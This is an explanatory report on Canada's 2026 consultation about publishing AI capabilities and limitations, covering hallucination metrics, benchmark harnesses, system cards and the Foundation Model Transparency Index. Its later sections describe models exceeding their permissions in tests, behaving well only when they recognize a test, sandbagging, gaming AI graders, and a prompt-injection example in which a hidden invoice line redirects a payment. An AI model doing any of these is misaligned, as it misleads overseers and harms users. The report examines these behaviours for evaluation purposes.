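# Public information on AI capabilities and limitations in Canada's 2026 transparency consultation

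## What the July 2026 consultation asked

In the summer of 2026, the Canadian government consulted the public on five subjects. The third was public information about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and where it fails. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that ran the consultation, wanted this information to be more widely available, more consistent across products, and easier to understand. It also asked who should supply the information, to whom, and whether the government should do anything to make that happen.

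*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), ISED's discussion paper for the consultation, describes a gap between what people rely on AI to do and what they can find out about it. The missing information is of two kinds: a system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and how its developers built it, especially the data they trained it on. Many leading developers voluntarily publish documents about their systems, but ISED found no common standard for what they should disclose, when, to whom or in what format. Much of the information is self-reported, with little outside checking, and the documents have become long and technical enough to be difficult for the public to follow.

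The department used a review of decisions on CanLII, the public database of Canadian case law, as its example of harm. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 44 courts and tribunals issued 132 decisions in which at least one party had cited a case that does not exist. In 96 of them, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had made the case up. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. The figures are good evidence that people trust AI output in settings where it fails, but weaker evidence that published information would have helped, because they do not show what warnings the litigants had seen before they filed.

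### Dates, process and origin

The consultation ran from July 23 to September 23, 2026. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, opened it by saying that Canadians need to know, among other things, "what these systems can and cannot do". Besides public information on AI capabilities and limitations, the consultation covered detecting AI-generated content, knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, tracking serious AI incidents, and tracking AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. In its news release, the Government of Canada (2026) invited replies from Canadians and residents of Canada, businesses, researchers, civil society organizations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups.

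ISED's official web page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), listed two ways to reply, an anonymous survey and an email address. The department would treat submissions as public documents and might post them online, so it told respondents to leave out anything personal or confidential. This was slightly awkward for companies because one question was about trade secrets, and they could argue that disclosure would damage them only in general terms. After the closing date, ISED was to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report. It said it might use AI tools to process the replies if it received a great many.

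The consultation followed from ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, or AI for All, which the government launched on June 4, 2026. An October 2025 consultation had drawn more than 11,300 responses and supplied much of the material for the strategy. The first of its six pillars is protecting Canadians and democracy, on the reasoning that people and businesses will not adopt a technology they distrust. Even so, Statistics Canada found that the share of Canadian companies using AI to produce goods or deliver services rose to 19.2% in the year before the second quarter of 2026, from 12.2% a year earlier.

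The strategy was narrower on transparency than the consultation that came out of it. In the strategy, the government committed to work on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, so that Canadians could better understand when they are interacting with AI or looking at its output. That commitment did not cover a system's capabilities and limitations. The closest commitments were separate. The strategy promised funding for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to carry out transparent evaluations of AI models, and a certification program to help Canadians identify trustworthy products. ISED therefore appears to have added the third area, or at least spelled it out, between June and July, and no specific earlier promise settled what should come of it.

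### Models, systems and the people around them

The questions depend on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model is the trained program that produces outputs, and many different products can run on the same one. A system is a working product that combines one or more models with instructions, data sources, tools and safeguards. The difference mattered in practice to ISED because a description of the model alone would leave out information that buyers need. A general-purpose chatbot may lack information about events after its training data ends, unless it can search for newer material. A specialized legal or medical tool built on a similar model may be more reliable within its field because it draws on a curated collection of sources and has extra safeguards.

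The department named three roles. Developers build AI models and systems. Deployers are organizations that integrate AI into the products, services or processes they offer or operate. Users are the people and organizations that ultimately use the systems.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software company builds an invoicing assistant on it, and a bakery subscribes to the assistant. The laboratory is a developer and the bakery is a user. The software company is a deployer because it has integrated AI into a product it sells, but it is also partly a developer because it has built a system. ISED acknowledged that a single company often "wears multiple hats", as when a model developer sells its own chatbot to consumers. A job applicant whose résumé goes through an employer's screening system fits none of the three roles. The department recognized that such people may need information,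 but it did not give them a name.

ISED defined transparency broadly as the availability of information about AI systems, such as when they are in use, how they work, and what their capabilities and limitations are. The information may be a disclosure, a notice, an explanation or a report. It may come from a developer or a deployer, and it may go to another company, to users, or to a government body. Needs differ by audience in the department's examples. A worker whose performance is assessed by an algorithm may want to know which factors count and how to contest the result, while a business shopping for an AI product wants technical documentation and a researcher wants aggregate data on emerging harms.

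This definition is broad enough to count a confidential filing to a regulator as transparency, although the public learns nothing from it. For the third area, this means that more transparency in ISED's sense need not bring more public information, and anyone who wanted public information had to ask for it specifically.

ISED also listed the instruments available to a government. It can pass binding legislation, support technical standards that independent bodies may use to certify companies, fund research and development, and issue voluntary guidance or codes of conduct. It can also attach conditions to government procurement, which affect only suppliers that want the government's business. The department expected an effective approach to combine several of these, depending on the risk and the setting. Canada already has a 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI that touches on capabilities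 and limitations.

### The four questions on information about AI systems

ISED first asked what people would like to know about AI to make informed choices about when and how to use it, and when and for which types of product that information matters most. The discussion paper listed some possibilities: what the system is for, what it generally does well, where it performs poorly, and when its output becomes unreliable. A person who knows these things can decide whether to use the product and whether to have someone check the result. The question is about priorities. People don't read everything, and an answer that asked for every available fact about every product would have been of little use to the department.

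The consultation next asked what businesses need to know to adopt AI safely and responsibly, whether they have access to that information now, and how the government can balance the need for more transparency against the protection of confidential business information. ISED observed that organizations that build a third party's model into their own applications may need more technical detail than the public does, including the model's known failure modes and security vulnerabilities. These customers increasingly ask developers for documentation before they buy, so developers already face some market pressure to provide it. But developers may withhold information because disclosure could expose proprietary methods or create security problems.

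ISED included input transparency, the disclosure of the data used to train a model, in the same question. Individuals may want to know whether a developer trained on their personal information, and auditors look for sources of bias. Writers, musicians and other rightsholders want to know whether the training data contained their work, so that they can seek a licence or enforce their rights. But training datasets are enormous, and ISED was unsure how much detail developers could feasibly disclose. The question is worded as if the reasons for and against disclosure both carry some weight. Respondents were left to say how much, and which claims of confidentiality are credible.

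ISED then asked who in the AI value chain, meaning the series of organizations from data collection to final use, is best placed to provide what information. This wording let respondents divide the task, with a developer reporting on the model and a deployer on the product. Such a division suits the value chain because, as ISED noted, each participant may have only a limited view of what the others have done. The question did not ask who should have a duty to provide the information, whereas ISED's questions on AI-generated content and interactions with AI asked who "should be responsible" for transparency.

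Finally, the department asked whether existing disclosure practices and legal frameworks give users and others the information they need. If respondents thought they did not, it asked where the gaps are and what the government should do about them. Respondents could also answer that current practice is sufficient and that the government should not intervene. The department's examples of possible action listed regulatory measures first, followed by guidance and codes of conduct, standards and technical solutions, research and development, literacy initiatives, and procurement requirements.

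Some questions at the end of the paper applied to all five areas. ISED asked whether action in any of them would be premature, how measures should allow for the circumstances of small and medium-sized enterprises, and how to keep federal measures coherent with provincial, territorial and international ones. It also asked how to design measures that will still work as the technology continues to change.

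### What "contemplated" means

ISED's discussion paper has no clause that would oblige developers or deployers to publish anything, including information on capabilities and limitations, so it sets no threshold for who would have to comply, no deadline and no penalty. ISED wrote that the strategy commits the government to work on AI transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes". Among other things, the department wanted advice on whether further action is needed at all.

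ISED called current practice inconsistent, devoted a case study to the damage, and said that the government "is considering a range of possible approaches", so it is fair to conclude that officials saw a problem. But calling a measure "contemplated" on this evidence is a fairly weak claim. It may mean that ISED named an option, as it did with standardized documentation templates, which it attributed to "some observers" and immediately followed with the objection that rigid formats may not suit such varied products. It may mean that ISED described a gap that a measure could fill, such as the rarity of detailed disclosure about training data. Or it may mean that ISED cited a foreign law, as it did with California's requirement that developers of the most advanced models publish basic information about them. Such a citation shows readers what others have tried but does not amount to a plan to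 copy them.

Several accounts of the consultation claimed more than its text supports. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026), written for human resources managers, took the consultation as a signal that disclosure obligations like Ontario's rule on AI in hiring "are coming federally", and said that the paper puts deployers "on the hook". ISED asked which organizations are best placed to inform users but did not assign the task to any of them. The article also said that the government was considering whether to require standardized documentation from developers. This is more accurate, since legislation was among the possible instruments and templates were among the ideas on record, but the magazine, not the government, combined the two into a single possible requirement.

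The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) correctly tells clients that the consultation does not predetermine whether Canada will adopt new legislation or other mandatory requirements. But a few paragraphs later, where it offers its services, the firm calls the open questions "proposed transparency measures" and "these proposals". Another firm, Marks & Clerk (2026), says more cautiously that the consultation "may signal future expectations" about disclosure and record-keeping. Hemmadi (2026) gave the plainest account, on the day of the launch. Although the headline, *Ottawa wants the public’s input on AI transparency rules*, overstates the story by mentioning "rules", the article reports that the government was not yet suggesting any specific measures and acknowledged that industry might already be dealing with some of the issues.

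The government's own language may have added to the confusion. The June announcement of the strategy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) placed "Improving AI transparency" under modernizing legislative frameworks, next to commitments on privacy and online safety, so a reader could easily infer that a transparency law was coming. By the time of the consultation, there were bills on privacy and online safety, which The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reported separately. The digital safety bill set out duties for chatbot companies and social media platforms, and the privacy bill included transparency requirements for automated decisions about people. Geist (2026) recommended a dedicated AI Transparency Act in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, a reply to the consultation, but ISED had not proposed one.

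## What it means to describe what an AI system can and cannot do

ISED's discussion paper treats "capabilities and limitations" as more or less one subject. A company disclosing them would have to report several different things, from the purpose it sells the product for to its training data's cutoff date. It can copy some of these from its own records but has to measure the others, and the results depend heavily on the method.

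### The kinds of information

The bakery in the earlier example, with its invoicing assistant, has a use for every kind. (The figures for the assistant are invented.)

The intended use is the purpose the developer or deployer says the system is suitable for. For the assistant, this might be drafting invoices and matching payments to them, but not giving tax advice. The seller can write this down without running any tests.

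A capability is a task that the system can perform with a stated reliability under stated conditions. For example, the assistant might copy the total from a typed supplier invoice correctly 98 times in 100. A limitation is a task or condition in which the system performs poorly, unreliably or not at all. The assistant might misread a third of handwritten receipts, for instance. A known failure mode is a more specific problem that someone has already observed, such as crediting a payment to the wrong customer when two customers have similar names. Knowing about a failure mode helps the bakery more than knowing about a general limitation, because it then knows which entries to check.

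The training cut-off date is the latest date covered by the model's training data. If the cut-off was in June and a province changes its sales tax in October, the assistant may keep applying the old rate without indicating any uncertainty.

Finally, a system may retrieve an answer from a source or generate it from patterns learned in training. The baker's assistant can look in the ledger to see whether the school has paid its bill, but it may generate a plausible answer when asked whether tax applies to a box of muffins. The two replies look the same on the screen. ISED noted that users may not recognize the difference, which can lead to fictitious court citations like those it counted. A retrieved answer is easier to check but can still be wrong. In a legal test described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models write memos and similar documents from a set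 of case files. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, checks whether the models attribute content to a file that does not contain it.

A company already knows its system's intended use, its cut-off date and whether it uses retrieval, and if it misstates any of these, the statement is plainly false. It learns about capabilities, limitations and failure modes from testing or from experience with customers, and it can describe these accurately and still mislead readers.

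### Task, conditions and error rate

The claim "The assistant can read invoices" would be true of a product that read one invoice in ten. To be useful to a buyer, the claim has to include the task (such as copying the total or every line), the conditions (such as typed or handwritten invoices, in English or French) and how often the result is wrong.

Figures alone do not solve the problem, as the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed. OpenAI's announcement at first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate had changed to 2% within hours, while the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate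 of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

So the same model had a hallucination rate of 2% or 51%, depending on whose page a customer read. Both figures could be correct, because Artificial Analysis uses very hard questions and calculates its rate only over those the model fails to answer correctly. A rate calculated over all answers to easier questions would be far lower. The two sources agree that the new model was a clear improvement, but a customer could not tell from the phrase "hallucination rate" what either company had measured.

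An average can also hide whether a system succeeds every time or only occasionally. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks that involved interpreting scientific images, and ran each task three times. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them. Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed a good deal in how consistently they solved them. A model that succeeds once in three tries "can" do the task in a loose sense, but a bakery that sends each invoice once also needs to know how often the model fails.

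### A model and the products built on it

Tests that hold the model fixed and change the rest of the system provide the strongest evidence for ISED's point that similar models can result in very different products.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which built the test, gives the model two scores, each obtained with different surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. The harness determines which tools a model can reach and what it remembers from one request to the next, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed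 long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9% score.

Customers can face the same problem even when the harness stays the same. Some developers release open models, which other companies can run on their own computers and sell access to. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 such services, covering six open models, with copies it ran itself according to the developers' instructions. Twenty-four of the services scored lower than the firm's own copy by more than chance would explain. Services offering the model GLM-5.3 scored between 67.2% and 99.3% of the reference score. One of them limited the model's output to 16,384 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model often reached this limit before giving an answer, and its accuracy on a set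 of hard science questions was 7.6%, compared with 63.6% for the reference copy. A buyer could not have learned of this from the developer's description of GLM-5.3.

Some facts about an AI product are not facts about its underlying model. ISED's paper describes a Toronto man who, in May 2026, was offered $27,162.79 for his car by "Quinn", a chatbot texting on behalf of a dealership. A sales consultant then withdrew the offer and said the dealership would pay at most $20,000, though it honoured the original offer after the man went to the media. He needed to know whether the chatbot had authority to make an offer. Only the dealership could have told him that, and even a perfect account of the underlying model would not have helped.

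Information about the model is still useful. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently, so gaps in its knowledge also affect products that look things up. A buyer can use these results to judge what to expect of a product, but someone still has to test the finished product to find out what it does.

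### How often a model guesses

AA-Omniscience is the factual test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 51%. Its current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model answers without search or any other tool, under instructions that admitting it does not know is better than answering wrongly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

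Another AI model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is partially correct if it is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures only what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, and the share of right answers is a separate figure. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, briefly explains why the two are kept apart. Most benchmarks give credit only for correct answers, so a model can sometimes gain a point by guessing but never by admitting that it does not know.

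In the fall of 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). (Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.) If each model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a number assumed here for illustration, that would leave 400 questions for each to get wrong, answer in part or decline.

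| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (assumed) | 600 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate (measured) | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 16 |
| Declined or partially correct | 164 | 384 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers | 28% | 3% |

If partial answers are rare, Astra declines about 164 questions and Argon about 384. The bottom row probably matters most to users. When Astra gives a definite answer to a question of this kind, it is wrong more than a quarter of the time, while Argon is wrong about one time in forty. Under the same assumption, Astra gives a false answer to about 24% of these hard questions, so the 59% figure is not the share of all its answers that are false.

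Assuming equal knowledge overstates Argon's performance. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In the example, Argon would score 58. But the highest net score on the page that lists Argon's 4% was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, so Argon must have answered fewer than about 56% of the questions correctly. Astra ranked second for correct answers, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose instead that Astra gets 650 right and Argon 550. Astra then gives 100 more right answers than Argon, but also almost 190 more wrong ones. Someone who can check each answer in a few seconds might reasonably prefer Astra, but someone who is going to copy the answers into a contract should not.

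Real models with equal knowledge can also differ in this way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other subjects. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a matching description 38.80% of the time. But Llama gave false descriptions 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama declined more often.

By contrast, the notice "AI can make mistakes" is true of both Astra and Argon, and would still be true if either made ten times as many mistakes. It doesn't help anyone choose between them or decide which answers to check. A more useful notice for Astra might be: "On specialized questions, when it cannot search, this system often guesses instead of saying that it does not know. Check names, dates and figures." People might not act on this notice, but they would know what to check.

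A low guessing rate has drawbacks. Several models in *KGHaluBench*, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions, and a product that refuses that often is not much use. Refusals can also mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Of 64 inspected replies in which a model had properly declined to explain such a concept, 17.2% still contained false information, usually about something related. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reply listed as "declined" in a table of results may still contain false statements.

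### Where the definitions run into trouble

A developer may replace its model every month or two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, then GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index but three points lower on its coding index. Most of that drop came from one question-answering test, where the score fell by 14 points because the new model was more likely to leave out key facts. A software company that switched from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would therefore have made its product worse at one task, and its old description of the product would have become wrong.

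The definition of a capability can account for changes in a model if the stated conditions include the version and the date, although every description then soon goes out of date. The tests change too. In October, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions in its test and removed those that had become too easy, and it warns that scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November therefore does not by itself show that the model got worse at admitting ignorance.

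Limitations are harder to define than capabilities, because a failed test may only mean that the tester used the wrong settings. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents, which makes its own software for running models, claims a larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, though that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

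ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it uses a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. That is a good reason for a leaderboard to use one, but the results are a poor basis for telling the public that a model cannot do something. A model that passes a test can do at least that much, but one that fails may still succeed with different tools, different settings or more effort. A developer's list of what its model cannot do is therefore provisional, and should record how hard the testers tried. A deployer can be more definite. If the bakery's assistant runs without the helpful settings, it has the limitation, whatever the model might do elsewhere.

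Test results are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because they then don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Behaviour already differs in a harmless way on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions encourage the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Few people give a chatbot that instruction, and without it a model that declined to answer in the test may guess.

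It is worrying if a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may be better behaved, but if it could recognize the test, the same 0% would show only how it acts when tested. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about sandbagging and finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's judgment, not a measurement. A model's skill at pleasing AI graders matters because they now grade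 many of the tests, although a question with one short correct answer leaves little room for it. These problems don't make the definition of a capability wrong, but a test score is weaker evidence of one when nobody has checked whether the model could tell that it was being tested.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use to disclose. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, a list that rules out few uses. A single overall score is not much help either. When Jackson and colleagues tested models in six subject areas, three laboratories each had a model that came first in at least one, and they advised choosing a model for the specific task where knowledge matters. Artificial Analysis' overall index consists mainly of English-language text, and the firm measures French separately, so a Quebec business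 could learn little from the index about how a model handles customers' messages in French.

The developer of a model like this can probably do no more than list the uses it has tested, with the results, and the uses it advises against. The intended use becomes definite only when someone builds a product on the model. The software company that makes the invoicing assistant can name one job, test the assistant on that job in both official languages, and publish how often it gets the total wrong.

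## What developers already publish about their systems

Before running its own tests, the software company that makes the bakery's invoicing assistant can read what the underlying model's developer has published. ISED describes three kinds of documents the company might find: model cards, system cards and safety frameworks. Some are very informative, but their contents vary greatly by developer, and they generally include little about training data.

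### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

The model card is the oldest of these. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, circulated the idea in 2018 and published it in 2019. They proposed a short document for each trained model, explaining what the model was for, how its makers had tested it, and whether it worked better for some groups of people than for others. A page or two can fairly well cover a program like one of their examples, which detected smiles in photographs. A general-purpose model with no single intended use is much harder to cover this way, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still treats the 2019 proposal as the baseline for judging newer documents. According to ISED, a model card today typically covers a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

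A system card describes how a deployed system behaves in practice, including the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the concept. Meta argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a business can't judge it from a description of the model alone. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A card about the shared model alone would not show which requests each product refuses. A system card is still of limited use to the bakery, because the model's developer writes about its own products and knows nothing about the invoicing assistant.

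A safety framework is a company-wide policy that explains how a developer identifies, assesses and manages serious risks. It often sets thresholds at which the developer will add safeguards or hold a model back. It does not tell a baker how well a model handles invoices. Outsiders can compare the framework with the system card for each new model to see whether the developer did what it promised. Developers publish these frameworks partly as a voluntary commitment and partly because some jurisdictions now require them.

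### What three readers could learn from one card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, along with a shorter list of numbered findings, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

The overview is the best starting point for an ordinary user. Parents can learn there that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. OpenAI also reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often, without any loss of safety. But these findings compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and don't show how often it still gets things wrong.

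The software company's assistant sends invoices, so the company would want to know that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to help with fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did when taking actions, not just answering questions. The company would still have to test its own product. It should also check the card's change log, because OpenAI revised the card on September 9, six days after publishing it. A deployer that had copied a passage into its own documentation on the first day would have needed to check it again.

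A researcher would probably learn the most. In the revised section on alignment, which is about whether a model behaves as its developer intends, OpenAI explained which tests it built after training the model. It also explained how one "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to the model's training and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These details matter because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. Another section covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is a fair warning about results like the 0% rate of exceeding permissions in its launch announcement. Ordinary users need the warning as much as researchers do, but few will look for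 it in a section on alignment.

Other developers emphasize different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through Anthropic's November 2026 card section by section. After a summary of training, it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, beginning with biological threats, and then cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents. Section 5.2, on prompt injection, is the most useful part for the software company. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a line in a supplier's invoice telling the assistant to change the account number for payment.

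### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough measurement of what developers publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. It covers developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models on which others can build products. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers against 100 indicators. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored thirteen.

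A company gets one point for each disclosure indicator it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. For example, one indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers whether the developer has published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its capability tests. The Index measures openness, so a company would earn the same points for publishing terrible test results as for publishing excellent ones.

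The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled reports from public sources, using an AI agent to help them search. The Index has no 2025 score for the remaining ten. These include Cohere, a Toronto-based language-model developer that declined to report and the company Canadian readers might most want to look up. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it put into answering.

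The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, which fits ISED's observation that business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Consumers rarely have the bargaining power to do that.

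| Subject | Average share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, subjects) | 15% |
| Data on how people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% |
| Impact (which products, businesses and governments use the model) | 29% |
| How the developer acquired its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
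| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards and guidance for those who build on the model | 75% |

Companies tend to be open about what customers may do with a model and fairly closed about what went into it. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas good capability scores help its marketing.

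The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The sharp drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test that year. Fifty-five of the 2025 indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and some became stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2024 average was also unusually high because companies prepared reports for the Index for the first time that year, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

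There is still some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. New questions probably don't explain all of that drop, since Amazon faced the same ones and lost only two points. The decline was probably real at some companies, but nobody can say how much of the average 17-point drop it explains.

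These scores also describe models released by May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Google DeepMind has since written in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it included more essential information than in earlier cards.

### How well ISED's diagnosis holds up

ISED complained of inconsistency, the lack of a common standard, poor comparability, self-reporting and technical complexity.

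There is very strong evidence that model cards are inconsistent. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and its test results. About 65% had something on safety testing and about 60% on uses to avoid. Developers frequently mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) likewise found good coverage of technical subjects and poor coverage of matters such as incident reporting and uncertainty. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found almost nothing in model cards on safety, ethics or performance. The performance finding is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure and may come from a different sample or a stricter standard, but all three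 studies found that safety and governance get less attention than engineering.

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so these cards are poor evidence about the companies behind the best-known chatbots. But documentation also varies among leading developers. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five leading models and found that OpenAI had written the most about safety tests, while Meta emphasized environmental footprint and safeguards, and xAI concentrated on refusals and misuse. In its July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Related models may well share most of their weaknesses, but customers for a robotics model also need to know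 how it fails when used in robots.

Public documentation also has large gaps on hallucinations, the failure ISED chose for its case study. Mamirov and colleagues used AI to search for and score public documentation on 50 models, with each model eligible for up to four points for its information on hallucinations. Together, the models received 76 of 200 possible points.

ISED's second complaint is slightly inaccurate, because developers have several standards to choose from, including model cards, system cards, datasheets for datasets and the templates that regulators are starting to issue. None is generally accepted, so each developer picks the parts it likes, and the effect on readers is much the same as having no standard.

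Readers have trouble comparing even models from a single company. In a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google DeepMind warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards, because the company keeps updating its tests. Google had good reason to replace tests that had become too easy, but a buyer who wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one needs other sources. Experts who compare the documents also reach different conclusions. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80% for its documentation, among the best scores of any company, while the Index ranked it joint last. The two teams looked at documents from different periods and weighted topics differently. Mamirov and colleagues reserved 45% of their points for safety tests and critical risks. The Index gives ten of its 100 indicators to risks and the developer's safeguards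 against them, and many more to data, computing and business practices, on which xAI disclosed very little.

The complaint about self-reporting is mostly fair. Only five of the thirteen companies in the Index named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and three published evidence that their safeguards work. Even an honest developer makes mistakes in a long document. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable had done best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". Customers who had relied on the first version might have paid for extra reasoning and got a worse result. To its credit, Anthropic listed the correction openly, but an outsider without the underlying results would have had trouble finding the error.

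But outsiders do some checking. Anthropic's November 2026 card has a section on a report about the model's capabilities by METR, an independent AI evaluator. Firms such as Artificial Analysis test models after release without the developer's permission. Critics also read the cards closely, and Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of misleading readers in the November card about one risk from autonomous AI. Outsiders can check a released model's answers to factual questions fairly easily, but claims about training data, internal safety tests or a model's behaviour before release are much harder to check because the developer controls access to all of these.

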